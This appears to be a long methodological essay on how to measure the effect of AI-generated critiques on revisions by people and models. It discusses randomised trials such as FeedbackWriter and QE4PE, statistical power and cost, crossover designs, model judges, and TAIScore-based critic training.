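The researchers randomly assigned the 11 assistants with their sections, although the abstract says they assigned students. With so few assistants, some strict or talented ones in one group could have distorted a single comparison, so the researchers swapped the conditions for the second assignment. Every assistant and student therefore experienced both, but people may carry over what they learned in the first condition. Several assistants who started with FeedbackWriter wanted to imitate its comments afterwards, but said they lacked the time to do so regularly. Any imitation would make the AI's effect look smaller.

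Average scores rose from 47% to 69% with FeedbackWriter and from 50% to 67% with human-only feedback. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, the researchers estimated FeedbackWriter's advantage at 5 percentage points (d = 0.50), or about two more rubric items satisfied.

This d can't be compared directly with Meyer and colleagues' 0.19, because it measures what AI suggestions add to a person's comments, whereas theirs measures what feedback adds to revising alone. It also seems to be scaled differently. Final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a 5-point difference gives a d of only about 0.3. The published figure was probably calculated using the smaller variation that remains after the model accounts for the student and the first draft. With d = 0.3, a student would move from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile, not to the 70th as the paper states.

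GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same steps that produced the suggestions. If it applies a rubric item wrongly, its suggestions could lead students to repeat the error in their revisions, which it would then score too highly. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of the model's judgements. This suggests that the model is generally accurate, but its errors could still favour one condition. Experts could address this by grading a sample of revisions from both conditions.

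Assistants also wrote more with FeedbackWriter. Students received 10.5 comments per draft on the first assignment, compared with 6.6 from assistants without the tool, and 15.1 compared with 7.5 on the second. They had nearly twice as many words to read. The AI's advantage may come largely from covering more of the rubric in the same working time, which is a benefit of the tool but isn't evidence that each comment was better.

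The day after handing in each revision, students could take a test on the same economics for extra credit. After adjustment, scores were 0.7 points lower with AI-assisted feedback than with human feedback alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The unadjusted averages were 59% with AI-assisted feedback and 56% without it, but the second test was much harder, and more of the results in the human-only condition came from it. That imbalance alone accounts for about 3 points.

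This analysis could have hidden a benefit because the researchers adjusted for the quality of the revision, which removes any learning that came from writing a better one. The effect on the conclusion would be small, since in their model an essay that is 5 points better goes with a test score less than half a point higher. A bigger uncertainty is that fewer students took the test after AI-assisted feedback (77% against 85% over the two assignments), although the researchers found no significant difference in participation.

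### Adoption inside a randomised trial

The FeedbackWriter study also reports that students' revisions scored higher when assistants adopted more of the AI's critical comments, by half a percentage point for each additional comment. The trial randomised only access to the suggestions, and the assistants decided how many to use, so this result is observational.

They may have used more of the tool's comments on days when they had more time, and also written better comments of their own on those days, or used more for students who seemed likely to respond. The tool offers a critical comment only when it judges that a rubric item is missing, so drafts with more gaps get more comments and have more room to improve. The researchers adjusted for the first draft's score, but two drafts with the same score can differ in how easy their gaps are to fill.

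The statistical evidence is also modest. The analysis tested four kinds of comment that assistants could add, and only this one was significant, with a p-value of 0.027. If none of the four mattered, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one result that strong. Showing assistants a random number of suggestions for each essay could test whether more suggestions lead to better revisions.

In trials of coding assistants, too, accepting more suggestions has not always meant performing better. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, randomly gave 243 programmers autocomplete, a chat assistant or no AI help. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted, and how often they copied code from the chat, tracked how helpful they found the assistant but not necessarily how well they performed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer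 Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with it. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), METR's follow-up in February 2026 found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers, which METR called "very weak evidence" because of selection effects. The slowdown is therefore no guide to current tools, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to distrust a reviser's own account of what helped.

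### Withheld comments

A no-feedback group shows how much a whole critique improved the work, but not which comments helped. Researchers can learn more by having the critic comment on the control group's drafts too, without showing the comments to the writers. After both groups revise, a judge who doesn't know which group a draft belongs to checks whether each flagged problem is gone. The rate at which the control group fixes problems it was never told about provides the baseline that an ordinary resolution rate lacks.

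Here is an invented result for a critic that makes two kinds of comment:

| Comment | Fixed when shown | Fixed when withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Claim without evidence | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The comments on evidence lead to three times as many additional fixes as the comments on typing errors, even though the resolution rate is more than twice as high for typing errors. People would have corrected most of the typing errors without the comments.

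The published averages from the FeedbackWriter trial allow a rough version of this calculation. GPT-4o checked every draft against the rubric in both conditions, but only some of the assistants saw the results. In the human-only condition, drafts fell 50 points short of a full score and revisions recovered 17 of them, or 34%. In the condition with AI suggestions, drafts fell 53 points short and revisions recovered 22, or 42%. So students made up about a third of the shortfall GPT-4o identified even when neither they nor their assistants saw its results. These are net figures, and the assistants in the human-only condition had often noticed the same gaps themselves, so the 34% doesn't show what students would fix without any feedback.

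For ICLR, writing hidden comments on all 22,364 control reviews would have cost only about $11,000, at roughly 50 cents per review. The researchers could then have counted how often reviewers clarified a vague criticism without being prompted.

A company with an AI code reviewer could run the same kind of trial by withholding the reviewer's comments on a random share of pull requests. It would have to decide in advance what to do if the reviewer finds a serious security hole in one of them. It could reasonably post the most severe comments in every case and test only the rest, though the trial would then not measure the effect of the severe ones.

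Researchers could also withhold a random half of the comments on each draft. This needs fewer people because each reviser serves as their own control, but the comments a student sees can affect whether they fix the problems raised in the hidden ones. A student who reads that the second paragraph lacks evidence may also check the fourth, which makes the hidden comment about the fourth look unnecessary. Or the student may spend so much time on the visible comments that they fix fewer of the other problems than they would have with no comments at all, which makes the hidden comments look more valuable than they are.

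Withheld comments reveal which changes a critic caused, but not whether those changes were improvements, so researchers still have to grade the work.

### The effect on people who act

Trials usually report the average effect on everyone who was offered a critique, including those who ignored it. Suppose that effect is 0.2 standard deviations and that 40% of people acted on the critique. If it made no difference to the other 60%, the whole effect must come from the 40%:

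effect per person who acts = average effect / share who act = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The random assignment is the instrument, because it changes whether people act on a critique without depending on their ability or effort. The division uses only the randomised comparison and the uptake rate. Directly comparing people who acted on a critique with people who didn't would mix the critique's effect with other differences between them.

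The estimate depends on the assumption that a critique can't affect people who don't act on it. Reading a comment might lead someone to reject the suggestion but rethink the passage and find a better solution. It might also waste their time or discourage them. Even small effects of this kind change the answer considerably:

| Effect on the 60% who don't act | Effect per person who acts |
|---|---|
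| −0.1 | (0.2 + 0.06) / 0.4 = 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 |
| +0.1 | (0.2 − 0.06) / 0.4 = 0.35 |

In the FeedbackWriter trial, assistants said that the tool's judgements alerted them to mistakes they had overlooked, and they could then write a comment in their own words. Such a comment would improve the revision without counting as an adopted suggestion. In the analysis of adopted comments, most of the tool's advantage (4 percentage points) remained after the researchers accounted for how many suggestions assistants used. Dividing the total effect by the adoption rate would credit the adopted comments with improvements that came about in other ways.

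The ICLR figures allow a test of the calculation. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 23.6% incorporated at least one suggestion, which is about 20% of all those selected. Dividing 14 words by 0.20 gives 70 additional words per reviewer who incorporated something, which is plausible. The same division for the authors' replies gives 48 / 0.20, or 240 additional words. That is a lot in response to 70 more words of review, though a more specific criticism may draw a much longer answer. The feedback may also have had effects that the calculation leaves out. For instance, authors who received one improved review may have written more in reply to the paper's other reviewers.

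The result also depends on who counts as having acted. By the researchers' count, about 560 ICLR reviewers updated their reviews after feedback without incorporating any of it. Some would have made the same edits anyway, but others may have reread their review only because a message arrived. Under a stricter definition, such as incorporating at least half of the suggestions, fewer reviewers count as having acted and the estimated effect per person rises, even though the reviews are the same.

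The effect per person who acted is mainly useful to developers for distinguishing a critic that helps a few people a lot from one that helps many people a little. Two critics with an average effect of 0.2 are equally useful overall, even if 40% of recipients acted on the first one's critiques and 80% on the second's. The first may have more room to improve, because presenting its critiques more clearly could persuade more people to act. But doubling its uptake would double its average effect only if the additional people gained as much as the first 40%, and some of them may have ignored the critique because it was wrong about their work.

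## The noise and cost of scoring critics with human revisers

Random assignment removes bias, but the result can still be too noisy to use. If the true effect of the feedback is the d = 0.19 that Meyer and colleagues measured, a plain comparison of final scores between two halves of their 459 students would detect it only about half the time. Comparing two critics is harder because the difference between them is probably smaller than the effect of either.

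### What else moves the score

Revisers differ in skill and in how much work they think a revision needs. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers extended code that a stranger had written with or without an AI assistant. Completion times varied widely but did not differ significantly between the two kinds of code. The developers' explanations for the variation included unfamiliar technology, trouble setting up their computers and personal "definitions of done". Writers also differ in when they consider a revision done, so one may stop when the flagged errors are gone while another polishes for an hour.

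A critique can improve some drafts more than others, since a nearly finished draft has little left to gain and a very weak one may need more than comments. The order in which revisers work on the drafts also matters, because they may improve with practice or get tired. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024), an experiment in which people drew software diagrams in 90-minute sessions, lists both effects among its threats to validity.

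Then there are the graders. Nelson and Schunn's two experts gave grades that correlated at only 0.45, so much of the variation in a single grade came from who happened to be grading. (Correlation plays the role for scores that kappa plays for labels.)

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give a general model for experiments in which people respond to stimuli under different conditions. Here the people are revisers, the stimuli are drafts and the condition is the critic:

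score = overall average + critic + reviser + draft + (critic × reviser) + (critic × draft) + (reviser × draft) + error

Suppose revisions average 60 points and critic A is worth 1 point more than the average critic. A strong reviser adds 6 points, and a hard draft takes away 4. This reviser likes A's terse style (+2), A misreads this kind of draft (−1), and the reviser knows the subject (+3). The error term, which covers the grader's mood, practice and fatigue, is −2. The revision scores 65, and the experiment is meant to measure only the 1 point that comes from critic A.

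Having the same reviser work with both critics removes the 6 points of noise for skill from the comparison, and having both critics comment on the same draft removes the 4 points for difficulty. The interactions with the critic remain, because they come from how well each critic suits a particular person or draft.

There is some evidence that the effect of a critique depends on who receives it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a field experiment that sent researchers AI feedback on their preprints. The feedback led to more revisions by authors with shorter careers, fewer well-cited papers or affiliations in places where English isn't dominant. In the contrasting groups, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the groups differ, since one estimate can be significant and the other not by chance. The experiment also measured revision rather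 than quality. Still, a critic that seems useless when tested only on senior authors might help students.

### Why both revisers and drafts count as samples

A developer might recruit hundreds of revisers and give them all the same ten drafts. Suppose critic A is better than critic B by an average of 0.2 standard deviations across all drafts of this kind, but its advantage varies from draft to draft with a standard deviation of 0.45. Its average advantage over ten drafts will typically differ from the true average by about 0.45 / √10, or 0.14. Adding revisers doesn't reduce this error because they all revise the same ten drafts.

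The developer has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is about 2.8 times its typical error. Even with unlimited revisers, this requires at least (2.8 × 0.45 / 0.2)² drafts, or about 40.

This is an instance of a general result from Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014). *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same stimuli, adding participants usually raises statistical power only up to a ceiling, which can be low. Researchers often overlook this. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets. Power is also capped when only three people revise the drafts, even if there are a thousand drafts.

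*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives an example with graders, in which three annotators scored the output of eight text-generation systems. A test that treated each item as an independent observation found a highly significant difference between systems (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but a test that treated the three annotators as a sample of those who might have done the job found no significant difference (p = 0.76). All three agreed on which system was better in only 5 of 28 pairs. The first test supports a conclusion only about those three annotators. The second has little power with so few annotators, so it doesn't show that the systems are equally good.

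Critics are nearly always meant for new drafts and new people. But if a company wants to improve only ten standard letters, those ten drafts are the whole population, and variation between them isn't sampling noise.

### Variation between professional translators

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators as they corrected machine translations of the same English texts into Italian or Dutch. Most of the translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong. A highlight is a very small critique that gives a location and a severity but no explanation.

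Of the study's 42 translators, 6 only prepared highlights and 12 only graded. The other 24 did the main editing task, with three for each language in each of four conditions: no highlights, highlights from a trained error detector, highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, and "oracle" highlights. The oracle highlights covered passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed. Each translator edited the same 325 segments.

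After everyone did a warm-up, the researchers sorted the translators into fast, average and slow groups. They then randomised within those groups so that each condition had one translator from each group. The fast group remained faster than the slow group in the later stages whatever highlights its members saw, and no kind of highlight made editing systematically faster. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time per segment, but only 41% without random factors such as the identities of the translator and the segment.

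The drop of 52 percentage points includes differences between segments, so it overstates the translators' share. It also measures time rather than quality. Faster translators did not produce noticeably smaller improvements, so quality may vary between revisers much more or much less than speed does.

The study also includes a version of the withheld-comment comparison. The researchers checked how often the text highlighted in each condition was edited by translators who had never seen those highlights.

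| Share of highlighted text edited | Translators who saw the highlights | Translators who saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, oracle | 37% | 18% |
| Italian, error detector | 28% | 14% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% | 11% |
| Dutch, oracle | 26% | 28% |
| Dutch, error detector | 24% | 28% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% | 22% |

The Dutch oracle highlights had an uptake of 26%, but people who couldn't see them edited slightly more of the same text. In Italian, roughly half of the uptake would have happened without the highlights.

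Without highlights, the three Italian translators edited 5% of the text and the three Dutch translators 14%. With highlights, the languages were much closer, at 12% to 16% for Italian and 9% to 11% for Dutch. Sarti and colleagues say the contrast was consistent across translators and suggest that cultural factors explain it. But three cautious editors in one unhighlighted group and three eager ones in the other would produce much the same figures. The 7,800 edited segments from the main task don't solve this problem, because each group had only three translators.

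### Sample size and cost

Suppose each reviser works on one draft with one critic, and n revisions are made with each. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). A two-sided 5% test requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero, and reaching that 80% of the time requires a true difference another 0.84 further out, or 2.80 in all. So:

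d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n = 15.7 / d²

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends 100 people per group for an effect size of d = 0.4, and the sample-size formula gives 98.

If revisers and graders earn $40 an hour, a revision takes 30 minutes and grading it takes 20, then each graded revision costs $33.33.

| True difference (d) | Revisions per critic | Total revisions | Cost |
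|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | $4,200 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 | $26,100 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 | $418,700 |

The last row may be the realistic one for comparing two good critics. If one critic improves revisions by 0.19, as in Meyer and colleagues' trial, and another improves them by a quarter more, the two differ by about 0.05.

These figures are optimistic. They assume that scores are roughly normal and equally spread in both groups, that nobody drops out, and that one grader per revision is enough. They exclude the costs of recruitment, training and running the critic. They also assume that revisions are independent, which is false if each person revises several drafts or if everyone revises the same few drafts.

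These estimates also assume a single comparison. *iRULER* (2026), a study of people revising their writing with different kinds of model feedback, used a significance threshold of 0.002 instead of 0.05 because it made up to 25 comparisons. At that threshold, the number of revisions needed for 80% power nearly doubles, and the d = 0.2 test costs about $51,500.

Brysbaert points out that when a small study does find a real effect, it tends to exaggerate it, because only an overestimate is large enough to reach significance. A critic chosen on the basis of such a result will probably perform worse than the study suggested.

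### Using each reviser twice

In a crossover design, each reviser works with both critics on different drafts. Half start with one critic and half with the other. Comparing each reviser's two scores removes differences in general skill between revisers. If a person's two scores correlate at r, the design needs (1 − r) times as many revisions as separate groups. At r = 0.5 and d = 0.2, that is 392 revisions by 196 people, which cost about $13,100.

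That correlation is the weak point of the calculation. It roughly equals the share of all variation in scores that comes from stable differences between revisers, and half is a high share. The share is lower in two examples, though neither involved revising text. In a worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, participants account for 29% of the variation, which would put the cost at about $18,500. In a study of facial attractiveness that Judd and colleagues cite, judges account for only 15%, which would put it at $22,200.

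Noisy grading lowers the correlation further. If independent graders' scores correlate at 0.45, as in Nelson and Schunn, the scores of two revisions by a perfectly consistent person would correlate at only about 0.45.

Greenwald (1976) sorts the side effects of testing people under several conditions into practice, sensitization and carry-over. Practice is manageable, because if everyone improves equally on the second draft, both critics benefit equally. In sensitization, people notice what differs between the conditions and react to it, which is harder to rule out when they have just read two very different critiques. Carry-over is the most serious when scoring critics, since a reviser may learn something from a good critique and apply it to the next draft.

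Suppose critic A is better than critic B by 0.2, and the half of the revisers who start with A do 0.1 better on their next draft, with B, because of what they learned from A. B's average then rises by 0.05, and the measured gap falls to 0.15. Detecting a gap of 0.15 takes 1.8 times as many revisions as detecting 0.2, so the cost rises from $13,100 to about $23,300. That removes nearly all the saving, and the estimated gap is still too low. The FeedbackWriter trial carried this risk because it swapped conditions.

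Drug trials deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) notes that this often isn't feasible in software research because participants would have to unlearn what they had just used. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) put a 15-minute break between tasks, which probably helps with tiredness but won't make participants forget what they learned. It also planned statistical tests for carry-over, but in a two-period design such tests can't distinguish carry-over from one group being better to begin with, or from a critic working better in one period than the other.

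Of the 67 crossover experiments Frattini and colleagues reviewed, only about 3% included carry-over in their statistical model. The share across the field is probably lower, because the review covered only papers that cited guidelines on the subject. The median experiment had 21 participants. At r = 0.5, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 with 80% power, but far too few to detect one of 0.2.

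### Using each draft twice

Two critics can be compared by having both comment on the same draft and giving each set of comments to a different person to revise. This removes the draft's difficulty from the comparison. Because nobody revises the same draft twice, there is also no risk that learning, boredom or a guess about the study's purpose will carry over from one revision to the other. However, the revisers must work on drafts they didn't write, and they may follow comments that the author would have had good reason to reject. The result may therefore not apply to people revising their own work.

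One experiment can use both pairings. Each reviser works with both critics, using a different draft for each, and each draft goes to a different reviser for each critic. Judd and colleagues call this a counterbalanced design. It removes the average effects of reviser and draft but brings back the risk of carry-over between a person's tasks.

If several people revise each draft using each critic's critique, researchers can tell whether a poor result came from the critique or from one careless reviser. But if the total number of revisions is fixed, every extra reviser per draft means fewer drafts. With 30 revisers doing 15 revisions each, a study could give everyone the same 15 drafts or give each person a different 15, for a total of 450. Judd and colleagues show that giving each person different drafts always has more statistical power. If 450 drafts are too many to find, they suggest splitting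 the revisers into groups. Three groups of 10, each with its own 15 drafts, would cover 45 drafts with no more work for anyone.

### Grading with less noise

If single grades correlate at 0.45, adding a second grader for every revision and averaging the two grades raises reliability to 0.62, and the study then needs about 28% fewer revisions. But each revision takes 70 paid minutes instead of 50, so the d = 0.2 test would cost about $26,500, almost exactly what it costs with one grader and more revisions. A second grader is therefore worth having when revisers are hard to find.

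Graders also have habits that persist from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the ideal number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset. A strict grader who gets most of critic A's revisions can decide which critic scores higher. The easiest protection is to give each grader equal numbers of revisions from both critics, in random order and without labels.

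Blinded paired grading goes further by having a grader judge which of two revisions of the same draft, one from each critic, is better. The draft's difficulty and the grader's strictness then affect both revisions equally. However, picking only a winner loses information. With d = 0.2 and scores within a pair correlating at 0.5, critic A's revision would win 58% of the time, and detecting that takes about 310 pairs, compared with 196 if the grader scores both revisions. Reading the revisions side by side may make the scores more consistent, which would reduce the number of pairs needed either way. Blinding can fail if, for example, one critic always recommends adding headings, because graders will soon learn to recognise its revisions. Graders may also prefer the longer revision, whichever critic prompted it.

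Adjusting for the draft's score reduces noise without changing how the work is assigned. If draft and final scores correlate at 0.6, adjustment cuts the number of revisions needed by 36%, from 784 to about 502. When every reviser brings their own draft, grading the drafts uses up most of the saving, and the total cost is about $23,400. If the revisions start from 40 shared drafts, grading the drafts costs only about $530 and the total is about $17,300. Subtracting the draft score to get the raw gain is less effective. It cuts the number of revisions needed by 20% at a correlation of 0.6, and increases the noise at correlations below 0.5.

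The statistical model can safely adjust only for variables that were fixed before the reviser received the critique. Adjusting for the number of comments a reviser accepted would remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Adjustment also can't make up for a very small sample. Brysbaert quotes a manuscript that justified its groups of 25 on the grounds that adjusting for a covariate gives more power, which he calls hopelessly overoptimistic. If the covariate had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, 25 people with adjustment would give about as much precision as 39 without it.

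Objective checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoid most disagreement between graders. For translation, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the texts, for example by deleting a "no" or replacing one enzyme with another, then counted how many the translators corrected. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those without. This benefit hardly showed in the graders' overall quality scores, possibly because the translators brought most segments close to the maximum score with or without highlights. Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

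Dropping the 20 minutes of grading would cut the cost of the d = 0.2 test to about $15,700, if the difference on the objective measure were equally large. But the check covers only planted errors. A critic that is good at spotting missing negations may give no useful feedback on a dull introduction, and thirteen errors are a small sample of the mistakes translators face.

### The price of an uptake log

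Companies already have the data to calculate an uptake rate. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used existing records to find that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. About 20 suggestions from each source would be enough to detect a gap that wide.

Smaller gaps in uptake take more comments to detect, but comments are cheap to judge. A company needs about 9,800 comments per critic to distinguish an uptake of 50% from one of 52%. If a model judges each comment in two calls, at an assumed cent per call, judging both critics' comments costs about $400.

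The simple calculation ignores the fact that the developers are also a sample. If each developer deals with 50 comments from one critic, and decisions by the same developer correlate at 0.1, the company needs 5.9 times as many comments and the cost rises to about $2,300. That is still less than a tenth of the cost of the d = 0.2 trial. However, the trial can measure the gain attributable to the critic, which an uptake rate can't do with any number of comments.

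Some measures of the finished work are nearly as cheap. Zhong and colleagues also compared the code before and after each adopted suggestion, and found that its size and complexity grew significantly more after suggestions from AI agents than after suggestions from people. Longer code isn't always worse, since adding a missing safety check also adds lines, but a team could use these figures to decide which adopted suggestions to send to a paid grader.

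Most of the $33.33 per revision pays for human time, so having models revise and grade would save the most money. But the results also depend on which model is used. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), replacing one model reviser with another on the same drafts changed the success rate for initially failed drafts by 45 to 77 percentage points.

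## Model revisers and judges in place of people

A developer can compare critics without recruiting anyone. Each critic comments on the same set of drafts, and one model revises every draft once per critique and once with no critique. A judge, usually another model, then scores the revisions. The revision without a critique is needed to measure how much of the improvement is attributable to the critique. It isn't needed to rank the critics, because the reviser's unaided improvement is the same on average for all of them.

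Using models to revise and judge is far cheaper than paying people. If each revision and its score cost 5 cents in total, the 12,560 revisions needed to detect a difference of d = 0.05 would cost about $630, compared with $418,700 for human revisers and graders. A model can also revise the same draft 20 times with no memory of its earlier attempts, so one critic's feedback doesn't influence the revision made for the next.

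The procedure uses models in place of both human revisers and human graders, and either substitution can fail while the other works. For example, a model that grades essays much as a teacher does may still revise them very differently from a student.

### Early comparisons

Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise the summary and improve it. The model saw the summary and a critique in "conditional refinement", and only the summary in "direct refinement". Conditional refinement appeared to do better, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. When the model wrote eight direct refinements and kept the best, the results were possibly better still. Writing critiques takes computing time that could be used for more direct refinements, so a fair control should get the same total computing time.

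Larger models improved their summaries by both methods, while small ones barely improved theirs by either. But the same model wrote the summary, the critique and the revision, so the experiment can't show whether larger models wrote better critiques or used them better.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison while training a model to give less harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had the model criticise its answers to harmful requests according to written principles, then revise them. To test whether the critiques were necessary, they also had it revise without writing one. A preference model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scored the revisions for harmlessness. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. In samples the researchers read from their largest model, the critiques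 were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Little of the raw gain in large models was therefore attributable to the critiques. The researchers kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

Critiques helped small models in this experiment but not in the one on summaries, perhaps because the tasks differ. Even a small model can probably detect that an answer helps someone break into a neighbour's wifi, but finding what a summary left out requires careful reading of the source. The large models may not have needed to describe the harmful content before removing it. The preference model was also less reliable at high scores, which could have hidden a difference between two sets of good revisions.

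McAleese and colleagues had people judge the critiques and did not measure revisions. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. In human evaluation, the models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. With this method, a weak reviser can't lower a good critique's score. But people may prefer a thorough critique that no reviser could act on, and the method wouldn't reveal that.

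Saunders and colleagues also measured whether critiques help people find flaws. They asked some summary writers to plant a flaw that was hard to detect, then had other people look for problems. Those who saw model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. The 18-point difference is attributable to the critiques, but it doesn't show whether critiques help people fix flaws.

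### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim and colleagues compared larger critics and revisers with smaller ones on 1,000 tasks from the writing benchmark WritingBench. One model, gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique without access to the revision, then rated adherence using both. WritingBench's own evaluator scored the drafts and revisions, which gives the raw gain.

The table shows how the three scores changed, on a 10-point scale, when a larger model replaced a smaller one. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

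| What became larger | Reviser | Critique quality | Adherence | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-4B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
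| Reviser, average of four comparisons | varied | same critique | +1.288 | +0.393 |

For the two smaller Qwen revisers, the 32B critic had lower adherence but higher gain than the 8B critic. A developer using these revisions to choose between the critics would therefore pick a different one depending on the measure. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, so this is only modest evidence that the two measures rank critics differently.

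Kim and colleagues conclude that larger critics bring little average improvement in gain. But the average improvement of 0.09 points is equivalent to 0.9 on the 100-point scale they use elsewhere. That is nearly as much as the 0.97 points by which Qwen3-8B improved its drafts on that scale when it revised them with no critique.

The effect of larger revisers is harder to interpret. A 32B model would probably improve a 4B model's draft more than the 4B model could, even without comments. This comparison has no run without a critique, so an unknown part of the 0.393 is unrelated to how well the larger models used the feedback. The increase in adherence is better evidence that they used it.

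One writing task shows how a better critique can have lower adherence. Qwen3-8B had written a martial-arts story involving calligraphy. The 8B critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of them. The 32B critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, characters' motives, climax, ending and dialogue together. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser used only isolated pieces of it, and adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50. Kim and colleagues call this a "reachability gap". They chose the example because it fits the pattern, so it doesn't show how common the gap is.

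The adherence score puts ambitious critics at a disadvantage. One of its four criteria is how completely the revision covers the critique's important points, so a reviser that makes all three small changes requested scores higher than one that makes three of eight large ones. Similarly, the Chinese graduate students implemented fewer of the most valuable comments than of the middling ones.

### Training a critic on the revisions it leads to

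A developer who trains a critic has to decide what to reward. Kim and colleagues propose TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. The judge sees the task, the draft, the critique and the revision, and rates four things from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable
- whether the revision follows it
- whether the revision improves the thing that the critic criticised
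- whether both stay faithful to the task

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which serves as the reward. No formula combines the four ratings. The prompt tells the judge to give a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. The judge therefore has to estimate the critique's effect by reading, whereas an experiment could measure it by also running a revision without the critique.

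During training, the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same model revises the draft under each. Training uses each critique's score relative to the other three:

advantage = (score − average of the four scores) / standard deviation of the four scores

If the scores are 4, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the fourth and less likely to write ones like the first.

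Kim and colleagues trained three versions of an 8B critic. They rewarded the first when a judge who hadn't seen the critique preferred the revision to the draft, the second for the quality of the critique alone, and the third using TAIScore. They then had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts with feedback from each critic and in three control conditions. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 before revision. The last column shows each raw gain minus the gain from revising without feedback.

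| Feedback | Raw gain | Attributable gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| A TAIScore critique of a different draft | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| 8B critic trained on critique quality | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| 8B critic trained on outcome | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| 8B critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 | 1.81 |

About two-thirds of the raw gain with the 120B critic would have happened without the critic, compared with about a third of the gain with the TAIScore critic. General advice added almost nothing, so the benefit came from comments specific to the draft. In human trials, by contrast, any message might help by motivating people to revise more carefully.

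The TAIScore critic did best, but the reason is less clear than Kim and colleagues suggest. They argue that one can't tell from a reward based only on outcome whether the critique caused the improvement. But all four critiques in a training group are for the same draft and the same reviser, so the improvement the reviser would have made alone is the same on average for all four, and it cancels out when the group's average is subtracted in training.

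The scale of the rewards may matter more. The outcome judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. If all four revisions were better than the draft, all four critiques scored 1 and the critic learned nothing from that draft. TAIScore has ten levels, so such ties should be rarer. Letting the outcome judge use ten levels as well would show how much of TAIScore's advantage comes from the finer scale. The comparison also leaves out the 8B critic before training, so it doesn't show how much any of the three rewards improved it.

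Kim and colleagues then used the revisions to train the model that wrote the drafts, so that its first attempts would be better. Its score rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with revisions from the TAIScore critic, and to 75.63 with those from the outcome critic. The TAIScore critic's lead was 0.33, about half its lead of 0.67 in direct revision. The lead may have shrunk because this training used only revisions that a judge preferred to the draft, which removes many of a weaker critic's failures. Training the critic and the writer in turn for three rounds raised the score to 76.72, perhaps because the critic could adjust as the writer's weaknesses changed.

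The most relevant result for other revisers comes from critics trained for the wrong one. Kim and colleagues trained TAIScore critics to help three different models, then used each critic's feedback to train Qwen3-8B:

| Critic | Qwen3-8B's score after training |
|---|---|
| Trained to help Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |
| Trained to help Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 |
| Trained to help Qwen3-8B | 75.96 |

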